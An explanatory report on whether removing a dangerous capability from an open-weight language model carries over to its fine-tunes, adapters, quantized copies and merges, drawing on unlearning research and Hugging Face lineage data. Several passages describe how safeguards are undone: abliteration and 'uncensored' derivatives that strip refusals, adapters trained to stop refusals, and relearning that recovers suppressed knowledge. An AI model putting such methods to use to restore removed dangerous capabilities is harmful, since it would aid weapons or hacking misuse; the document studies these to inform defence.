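# Whether removing a dangerous capability from an AI model carries over to its derivatives

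## What does it mean for a removal to reach a model's derivatives?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Some developers keep the files containing these weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if the public can download its weights, whether or not the developer releases the training data and code.

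Publishing the weights limits what a developer can do about a mistake. If a closed model turns out after release to know too much about making biological weapons, the developer can change the one version that everybody uses. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o this way in April 2025, going back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close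 an open one. It adds that a fix to an open model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

Those downstream developers usually alter the model and publish the result as a new file, with a new name and different weights. That file is a derivative, and the model it came from is its base model.

### How people make derivatives

The most common way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on extra data, for instance to make it better at law or Portuguese. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the result equals the original weights plus a long list of changes. An adapter gets a similar effect from a much smaller list, because the publisher leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a compact add-on. In the usual design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to a table of weights comes from multiplying two thin tables. For a 4,096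 by 4,096 table, which has 16.8 million entries, the thin tables might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, with 65,536 entries in total. An adapter file contains only the add-on, so its user has to supply the base model.

Quantization rounds each of a model's weights to the nearest value in a smaller set. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4, for example, cuts the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and lets the model run on cheaper machines, which is why Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, suggests that developers publish quantized versions too. Pruning also saves space, by deleting weights (or whole blocks of them) that seem to contribute little.

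Merging combines two or more models of the same shape. In the simplest case, the publisher averages their corresponding weights without any training. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". If the student starts from random weights, it gets none of the teacher's weights, only its behaviour on the texts used for the imitation.

Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site's guide to the description files that accompany models, lists four relations that a publisher can declare between a model and its base: finetune, adapter, quantized and merge. The publisher of a merge names two or more parents. Pruning and distillation have no label of their own. These operations can follow one another, as when one person fine-tunes a model, a second merges it with another model, and a third quantizes the merge. Casper and colleagues note that open models often go through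 many such stages across several jurisdictions. The chain of parents behind a derivative is its lineage.

### Three ways to take a capability out

A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability can start with refusal training, which trains the model on many dangerous requests, each paired with a polite refusal. This makes the model less likely to use its dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The right prompt or a little more training can therefore bring the capability back. Some people do this on purpose and publish the resulting model as an "uncensored" derivative.

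Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define its aim as eliminating the influence of chosen data or knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. The developer needs two collections of text: a forget set, which stands for what should go, and a retain set, which stands for what should stay. One simple method, gradient difference, minimises

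loss = −(error on the forget set) + (error on the retain set)

so that training runs backwards on the dangerous text and forwards on the rest. Another, representation misdirection (RMU), works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. It pushes them in a random direction when the text is dangerous and holds them in place when it is not.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, distinguish two goals for unlearning. Output suppression aims to make the unwanted outputs improbable. Approximate retraining is more ambitious and aims to produce a model close to one that never trained on the forget set. This second goal is well defined when the developer knows which documents taught the model a fact. For a capability such as virology, usually nobody can identify the documents that taught it, and the forget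 set is only a sample of the subject.

The expensive way to remove a capability is to train a new model on filtered data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights. They listed terms typical of dangerous biology, and their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more of them, which came to 8.42 percent of the main training text. The filtering itself took little compute, but each version of the filter required a complete training run. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

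### Suppression, erasure and a test that cannot separate them

Removing a capability can mean suppressing the knowledge behind it, which leaves that knowledge hidden in the weights, or erasing it, so that none is left to recover. Refusal training is designed to suppress. Filtering the training data has the same result as erasure if the filter catches everything, because the model never learns the knowledge. Whether unlearning erases knowledge or only suppresses it is disputed. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by which of the two they are meant to do, and argue that even those meant to erase knowledge mostly suppress it.

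Part of their evidence comes from models trained on facts about invented authors. After unlearning, the activations for questions about the "forgotten" authors formed a separate cluster, far from those for retained authors and those for authors the model was never trained on. If no trace of the forgotten facts remained, the activations for forgotten authors should resemble those for authors the model was never trained on. Instead, the model still detected the forgotten authors, and this triggered the wrong answers. Suppression and true removal are probably better seen as the ends of a scale. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places weakened, partly recoverable knowledge between them.

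Most experiments on dangerous knowledge measure it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released it as 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The set described in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, has 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the experts who wrote the benchmark used proxy questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine these pieces into a plan.

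Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent on average. On 1,273 questions, guessing would score between roughly 22.6 and 27.4 percent 19 times out of 20. Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. Its biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, and its cybersecurity score fell from 42.9 to 24.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points.

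A score of 25 percent can look like a removal even when the model still has the knowledge. Three different models could get that score: one that never trained on the subject, one that learned to pick option A whenever a question mentions a virus, and one that still has the facts but in which unlearning disrupted the step that turns them into an answer. The benchmark records only which letter each model picks, so the score can't distinguish between them.

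Li and colleagues wrote that a model that scores low "likely" lacks the knowledge, but they also accepted that answer accuracy cannot establish full removal. So they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and these did barely better than chance. This is some evidence that the knowledge is not merely hidden, but it is limited because a linear probe can find knowledge only if the model represents it in a simple, linear form.

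An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that no test of a model's ordinary outputs can establish whether a capability is gone. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean, but with further training on Korean it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, an effect called relearning.

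Relearning can itself be used to test whether information was removed. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a careful version of this test in 2024, which one of them explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. They start with a set of unrelated facts that should all be gone, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the others. Learning the year of one event doesn't help anybody date another, so if the retrained model gets the other dates right, they were still in its weights. By this test, the unlearning techniques they tried were much closer to refusal training than to removal.

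One commenter on the post wondered whether the test is too strict, because even a perfect removal might leave a gap that a little related data would quickly fill. The author replied that an attacker could fill the gap too. That seems right for anyone worried about misuse, since the risk depends on how easily the capability can be restored, whether or not it was truly removed.

### One family of five models

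Suppose a developer publishes a model, B, and somebody fine-tunes it and publishes the derivative D1. Later the developer removes a dangerous capability from B and releases the cleaned model, B′. Somebody else fine-tunes B′ and publishes D2. A hobbyist then averages D1 and D2 into a merge, M. In this example, d1 and d2 are the changes that the two fine-tuners made, and r is the change that the removal made to B's weights.

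| Model | How it comes about | Its weights |
|---|---|---|
| B | The developer's original release | B |
| D1 | Fine-tuning of B, before the removal | B + d1 |
| B′ | Removal applied to B | B + r |
| D2 | Fine-tuning of B′, after the removal | B + r + d2 |
| M | Average of D1 and D2 | B + ½d1 + ½d2 + ½r |

For safety purposes, a removal reaches a derivative if someone with the derivative would find it about as hard to obtain the dangerous capability as someone with B′ would. This standard is relative to B′, so if B′ has only had refusal training, the removal can fully reach every derivative and still achieve little.

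The removal does not reach D1 by itself. D1's weights do not include r, and releasing B′ does not change copies of D1 that other people hold. Someone has to rebuild D1 on top of B′ or change D1 directly. They could change it directly by adding r as a weight patch or by running the developer's unlearning procedure again on D1, but the procedure may have a different outcome on D1 than on B. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned base models on the same four datasets in four different orders and then applied identical unlearning to each. The resulting damage to the models' arithmetic varied by over 20 percent depending on the order, and unlearning was slowest when the material to forget had come last in training. Their result covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so a method that uses a retain set might transfer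 better, but a procedure tuned on B would still not account for the training that only D1 received.

D2 starts with the removal, since r is part of its weights, so the worry is instead that d2 will undo it. This could happen even if the maker of D2 intends no harm. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. If the removal merely suppressed the knowledge, so that it is still in B′, d2 only has to uncover it, and rounding or pruning might do so as well. If the removal erased the knowledge, the maker of D2 would have to teach it to the model again, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

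M contains half of r, but that does not determine how much of the capability remains, because a network's behaviour is not proportional to its weights. Half of the update could leave the capability nearly intact or suppress it almost as well as the whole update. The sum also assumes that B′ is an edited version of B. If the developer instead trained B′ from scratch on filtered data, the two models may share a design, but their weights do not correspond, and a plain average of D1 and D2 would probably produce gibberish. Even when a merge works, knowing which models went into it is not enough to establish whether M inherited the dangerous knowledge from D1, so somebody has to test M itself.

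## How many derivatives do open models have, and do public records show them?

Testing a merge such as M takes some effort, and there are too many derivatives for anyone to test them all by hand. Hugging Face's public catalogue, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reports that in 2025 the total was over 2 million and users were increasingly making derivatives instead of only downloading other people's models.

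The largest family of derivatives comes from Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count, which gives exact totals for Qwen and Google but only ratios comparing Qwen with Meta. The two Meta figures below are calculated from those ratios.

| Base models | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 151,448 |
| Google | 82,506 |
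| Meta, all models | about 58,000 |
| Meta, Llama models only | about 32,000 |

Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models, is the third-largest source in the count, between Google and Meta. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's version of a Qwen model gets Alibaba's weights indirectly. If Alibaba corrected the model, people who rely on Unsloth would get the correction only after Unsloth repackaged it.

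Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives in the same month, about twice Hugging Face's number. The two counts may differ in what they include, such as derivatives on other sites, so both should be treated as rough. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and a fix to one of them could carry over only to that model's descendants. Based on Hugging Face's total, each model has about 330 descendants on average, though the popular ones probably have many times more.

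The longer it takes to remove a capability from a model, the more derivatives people make from the version that still has it. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. That is roughly 40,000 in total, or about a quarter of all the derivatives it had by August.

### Most fine-tunes are one step from their base model

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each model to the parents its publisher declared. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen children were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

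Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but long chains are rare. Excluding merges, the data contain 191,072 fine-tunes with a declared parent. The paper's counts of longer chains imply that 40,922 of these (21 percent) also have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6 percent) a recorded great-grandparent. A warning sent only from base models to their direct fine-tunes would therefore reach nearly four in five of these fine-tunes. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because this count ignores quantization, and some apparent base models may be quantized copies of other models.

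Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences and model cards of parent models and their children. The licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet when a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't require this. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Many derivatives' cards would probably not repeat a safety warning from the base model's card.

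A derivative is more likely to inherit a model's abilities than its documentation. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted benchmark scores for 2,934 models and found that knowing a model's lineage noticeably improved the predictions.

### What people actually download

A count of files gives an unused model the same weight as one with a million users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts downloads instead, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, 851,000 passed the paper's threshold of 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. More than half of the models are therefore barely used. A fix meant to prevent accidental harm could skip them with little loss. Their low use offers little protection against deliberate misuse,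 because someone looking for the old weights needs only one obscure copy.

Tags often leave out how a model was made, so Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to read the model cards, papers and code behind 2,875 of the most downloaded models. The annotators counted a model as derived only if its makers had trained, quantized or merged another model's weights, not if it just shared a design or code. This definition leaves out distilled models that started from random weights, though they too may have dangerous knowledge.

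Over the whole period, supervised fine-tunes (trained on examples of the desired answers) made up 21 percent of the downloads in this sample. Another 16 percent went to models with continued pretraining, which means further training on large amounts of ordinary text, and 4 percent to quantized models. The mix has changed quickly, however:

| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|
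| Quantization | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, including adapters | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The growth of quantization makes a fix somewhat easier to spread, because the publisher of a quantized copy can replace it by running the same conversion on the cleaned model, with little or no training data. Replacing a fine-tune requires the data and settings that its maker used, which may be private or lost. Repackaging is also concentrated among a few organisations. Three that specialise in it accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

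Responsibility for the base models is spread across more developers. When Longpre and colleagues credited each download of a derivative to the developer of its base model, developers outside the top 20 went from 20 percent of downloads to more than half, while Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their earlier dominance. An agreement among the largest developers to remove a capability would therefore not cover a large part of what people download. How much that matters for safety is unclear, because the totals include image and speech models, and many small developers' models could not help anyone build a weapon.

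### Licence terms fade within a few steps

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested whether a model's licence restrictions, such as bans on use for weapons, surveillance or malware, stay visible in its derivatives. In October 2025 they collected data on 2,142,823 public repositories, each containing one model's page and files, and extracted 1,033,781 links between parent and child models.

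The links between models and their parents came first from declared base models, then from the text of model cards and from name endings, such as those that mark quantized copies. On 417 repositories, about 94 percent of the extracted links matched the parents that GPT-5 identified from the same pages, and the method found about 94 percent of the parents on GPT-5's list. When GPT-5 found no parent, the method still assigned one in about 31 percent of cases. Neither the method nor GPT-5 could detect a parent that the page did not mention.

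Xu and colleagues then took 1,916 base models with use restrictions and followed their 133,812 known descendants for up to ten steps. A rule-based program searched each licence for restrictions. The share of descendants that still showed restrictions halved every 1.31 steps, so that

share after h steps ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

This works out at 59 percent after one step, 35 percent after two and 20 percent after three.

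They also asked whether each derivative was auditable, meaning that an outsider could determine from the public licence information which restrictions apply to it. A model fails this test if it or any of its ancestors has no recognisable licence. Some merges of models with conflicting terms also fail. A derivative that replaces its parent's terms with the MIT licence is often auditable, even though the restrictions are gone, because the record is clear.

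Only 38 percent of derivatives were auditable after one step. The share sometimes exceeded 50 percent between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 percent at the sixth and 9 percent at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which the share is 20 percent or less. That threshold is a choice, and at 40 percent the horizon would be the first step. The one-step figure seems more important because most derivatives are close to their base model.

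When only some of a merged model's parents had use restrictions, its publisher chose a permissive licence in 6.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent when all the parents had restrictions. The age of the models might explain part of this small gap.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence with strict conditions on reuse, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average score fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between about 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. An exponential curve fitted to these data had a half-life of 6.74 steps, but the fit was poor.

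They attribute the difference to packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable files, whereas a model's terms survive only if each new publisher repeats them. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The Python scores measure how strict a licence is, not whether anyone can work out which terms apply. Xu and colleagues also excluded packages without a recognisable licence, although missing licences are the main reason models fail their audit. The loss at the first step is also about as steep for packages as for models, and the two differ mainly further down the chain.

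### Would a safety notice fade in the same way?

Suppose a developer discovers that a model can help make a biological weapon, releases a version with that capability removed and wants to notify everyone with a derivative. If the notice depends on each publisher copying it from the parent's page, the audit suggests that most of it would be lost within a few steps. It might be copied even less often than a licence, which is already there when somebody makes a derivative, because the publisher would have to return to an old page and add the notice.

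The derivatives in the audit are still traceable, because Xu and colleagues followed public links to reach models seven steps down. About 91 in 100 of those models have unclear licence terms, but all of them have a known path back to a base model. A host with the same links could send the notice directly to every publisher, whatever the licences say. A missing parent link would prevent this, and the audit cannot measure how many links are missing because it began with known ones.

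The same difference affects the remedies that Xu and colleagues simulated. In one, Hugging Face gives models without a licence the strictest terms found among their ancestors. Applying this to half of the models concerned left the horizon at seven steps, mainly because many of them have no ancestor with a usable licence. Requiring a licence for every model, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better. The average horizon rose to 8.5 steps when the rule covered half of the models and to 19.8 when it covered three quarters. A safety notice should be easier to pass down than a licence, because it starts with the original developer and so always has a source. Xu and colleagues also propose a register of derivations maintained by the platform itself, which would suit notices well. Telling a publisher about a danger still does not ensure that the model gets fixed, and some accounts may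 have nobody reading their messages.

### Uncensored derivatives

Some publishers would not want the fix. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" that July. Abliteration builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer.

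Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that abliterating a model had recently become much easier for people without expertise.

A count by tag is only approximate, since it misses publishers who don't use the tags and may count several quantized copies of the same model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories for its study of models with altered safeguards, more than the tags showed nine months later, most likely because it used a broader search. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of the use of such models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write that the difficulty of picking these models out from everything else on the site is an obstacle to research.

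The tagged models are about 0.2 percent of the catalogue, but some are very popular. In late October 2026, two trending models on Hugging Face with "uncensored" in their names had 2.18 million and 1.73 million downloads. The first generates images, so it isn't relevant to weapons knowledge.

The makers of roughly 6,500 derivatives tried to reverse refusal training. This count does not measure how many of those derivatives contain dangerous knowledge, because abliteration cannot add knowledge that the base model lacked.

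### What the records leave out

All of these counts cover only public pages on one site. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff usually has no reason to publish the result, and people can also share models on other sites or send the files directly. Xu and colleagues left out repositories with restricted access, and Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data. Copies of a deleted model could still be in use on thousands of machines without appearing in either study.

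Undeclared parent models are harder to account for. Laufer and colleagues could link a model to its parent only if the publisher had recorded the relationship, and about a third of the models in their snapshot had no model card. Many of these may be derivatives whose publishers never named a parent. Comparing models' weights can reveal some of the missing links.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and for many of their results they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading models that nobody is using. For example, routine tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically download a small Meta model from 2022. Download counts can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions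 of people.

The gaps in public records are also unlikely to be random. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous capability has good reason to leave the base model field blank or not publish at all, while a publisher who names the base model and keeps the page up to date is easy to notify and may well welcome a fix.

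## What happens to existing copies when the original is fixed or withdrawn?

Even publishers who want a fix don't get it automatically. The maker of D1 downloaded B, changed its weights and saved the result as a complete file, which has no working link to B. D1's page may name B as its base model, but D1 runs without that information, so it keeps working even if the developer deletes B. The same is true of quantized copies, pruned models and merges, since each has its own full set of weights.

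Users of a hosted model have no copy, so they get a fix whether they want it or not. Fixes to ordinary software reach some copies but not others. A program usually comes with a list of the packages it needs, and an installer fetches them by name. When the maintainers of a package fix a flaw, they publish a new version under the same name, and programs that accept newer versions get it at the next installation. Some programs require one exact version, which prevents unexpected changes but preserves the flaw. Audit tools such as pip-audit and npm audit find these cases by comparing a program's list of packages with published security warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, write that equivalent tools for AI models either do not exist or are still immature.

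A fix can arrive automatically only if someone has a reference to the weights, which is a name that a program looks up when it needs the model. Most derivatives are copies instead, and adapters are the main exception.

### Adapters and programs that load a model by name

Each adapter comes with a configuration file that names its base model. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loading software reads this name, loads that base model and applies the adapter to it.

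The configuration file also has a field for the version of the base model, but it is empty in both examples in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*. Unless the user specifies a version, the software requests "main", the label for the current version. According to a reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a label like this points to a fixed snapshot of the files. If the developer uploads B′ under B's name, "main" will then point to B′. An adapter made for B will load on B′, even if its maker no longer maintains it. The same applies to any program that loads B by name without specifying a version.

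People can also request one exact snapshot by its identifier. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends this for models that come with their own code, in case somebody has changed it. The advice is sensible for security, but a program that follows it also won't get the version with the dangerous capability removed.

The result therefore depends on how the developer publishes the fix:

| What the developer does | Full fine-tune, quantized copy or merge of B | Adapter or program that names B | Adapter or program that names one exact snapshot of B |
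|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes B′ under a new name | Keeps the old weights | Still loads B | Still loads B |
| Uploads B′ under B's name | Keeps the old weights | Loads B′ the next time it fetches the model | Still loads B, unless the developer also deletes the old snapshot |
| Deletes B | Keeps the old weights | Stops working, unless the user has a saved copy of B | Stops working, unless the user has a saved copy of B |

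Withdrawing the base model gives people who saved a copy a reason to turn their small adapters into complete copies of the dangerous model. Hugging Face suggests that people who share an adapter merge it into the base weights if users can't get the base model themselves. The merged file contains all the base weights, and nobody can separate them from the adapter again.

### What an adapter does on the cleaned model

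Suppose one weight in the base model, B, is 0.50 and an adapter adds 0.10 to it, making it 0.60. Removing the capability then lowers the weight to 0.30 in the new base model, B′. If the adapter is loaded on B′, the weight becomes 0.40. If the adapter's maker had already merged it into B, the weight in the merged file would still be 0.60.

For the model as a whole, with a for the adapter's changes and r for the removal, the weights go from B + a to B + r + a. The removal is now part of the sum, but the adapter may not work as well as it did. Training fitted a to the numbers that B's layers pass to one another. If x is the input to one table of weights, the table's output on B′ is

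(B + r + a)x = Bx + rx + ax

The adapter's contribution, ax, changes whenever the removal has altered an earlier layer, because that changes x. The difference is probably minor if r is small, but a large r could spoil the skill the adapter was meant to add.

The problem is worse if the developer trained the cleaned model from scratch. If that model has the same design as B, the adapter will load without an error, because all the tables have the expected names and sizes. But the adapter's corrections were fitted to different weights, so the output would probably be poor, and a user might not guess why.

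The adapter might also undo the removal. An adapter trained to stop B from refusing requests may work on B′ too, especially if B′ has only had more refusal training. How often this happens has to be tested. Applying the adapter to B′ gives B + r + a, the same result as adding the developer's change to a fully merged model, so experiments with weight patches are also evidence about adapters.

Even if the combination works well, it helps with only a small part of what people use. Adapters and similar fine-tunes made up less than a tenth of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample, and some of these were presumably merged files. Developers also have reason not to overwrite a model that people rely on, because doing so would change how other people's products behave without warning.

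### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI limited the hacking ability of its latest open-weight model and gave that model a new name. The earlier model, Kimi K3, dates from July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3 and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

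The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average. The best American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

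K3 did worse on the other test, which consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports.

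Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, according to Moonshot, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

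To measure the effect, Moonshot used an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
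| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Without them, the new training would have raised the success rate by 57.2 percentage points, and they prevented 9.5 of these. One likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and leaving hacking material out of the later training can limit new abilities but doesn't remove what K3 had already learned.

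These scores are not a general measure of hacking ability. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but none of the V8 ones to the same standard, so Moonshot's test is probably easier. In December, AISI published its own test of the new model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares it with a closed model that Anthropic released in June. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

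That is roughly compatible with Moonshot's goal. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, a much weaker goal than making a model that can't hack. AISI's comparison found that K3.1 Pro matched the best closed models from about five months before its weights came out. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in this area.

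Moonshot AI released the weights as planned. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, on a separate page from Kimi K3's. An adapter or program that specifies Kimi K3 therefore still loads Kimi K3, and the release did not change K3's existing derivatives.

The old copies of K3 are not the main worry in this case, because an attacker who can run either model would choose its successor, K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking. If K3 had been the better of the two at hacking, the cuts would have protected the public only from attackers who upgraded.

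The cuts also helped because the version that scored 90.5 percent was never public, so nobody outside Moonshot could have made a derivative of it. Before release, a developer controls every copy, so a decision to leave something out applies to all of them.

The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. People who customise a model this large have a strong incentive to share a small adapter instead of a complete file, so a larger proportion of its fine-tunes may be adapters that refer to the original model by name. A later fix could reach these, but only if Moonshot uploaded it under the existing name.

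### Warnings that stay with the original file

A developer who can't replace other people's copies can still publish a warning. Nobody seems to have measured how warnings about a model's dangerous knowledge spread, but Nguyen and colleagues studied the related problem of model files that are unsafe to open. Many of these files use Python's pickle format, which can contain commands that run when someone loads the model. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without such commands.

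Researchers took 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026 and searched for them in public code and among the declared parents of other models. About 22 percent of the flagged models appeared in at least one project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They were mentioned 21,313 times across 5,040 projects, and 1,239 online demonstrations on Hugging Face also used flagged models.

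Some of this use is harmless. The model with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated testing. The totals also combine code written before and after a warning, so we can't tell from them how many developers saw a warning and ignored it. However, the programs that load these models had very little protection. Nguyen and colleagues examined 554 places in code that loaded a flagged model, and 553 of them met the conditions for the flaw to cause harm. None of the recurring patterns of use they identified included a check of where a model came from or whether its file was the expected one.

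Because these projects refer to the model by name, the publisher of an unsafe model could still help many of them by uploading a safe file under the same name. Fine-tuned children are harder to help because they are copies. The study found 419 of them, descended from 136 flagged models. The database had flagged only 43 of these children, but the other 376 aren't necessarily safe. One flagged parent, a model that classifies the mood of a text, has more than 655,000 downloads and 24 children. Four of the children had moved to the safer format, and the rest still had the old one. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, and several of those that had been scanned produced warnings.

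According to Nguyen and colleagues, warnings stay with the scanned file, while the risk passes to fine-tunes, packages and applications. Their figures are probably too low, because they too depend on declared parent models.

Dangerous knowledge should be harder to deal with than an unsafe file. A fine-tune inherits most of its parent's knowledge, whereas file flaws often seem to be introduced anew, since only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent had a parent that was also flagged. Scanning a file for suspicious commands also takes much less work than testing a model for expertise in virology. Finally, the publisher of a fine-tune with an unsafe file can repair it without help from the parent's developer by saving the same weights in the safer format, but removing knowledge requires the publisher to change the weights.

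Users also have less incentive to replace a dangerous derivative than an unsafe file. Someone who loads an unsafe file puts their own computer at risk, so they have a good reason to heed a warning. If a derivative could help a stranger make a weapon, its users lose nothing by keeping it, and replacing it takes time and might reduce performance.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend machine-readable vulnerability records for models, similar to those that software audit tools use, which sites and programs could pass down a chain of fine-tunes. A record might list B as having a dangerous capability and B′ as the corrected version. A tool could then alert anyone using D1, as long as D1's page lists B as its parent. Someone would still have to make a corrected D1 for those users to switch to.

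## Can the fix be applied to existing derivatives as a weight update?

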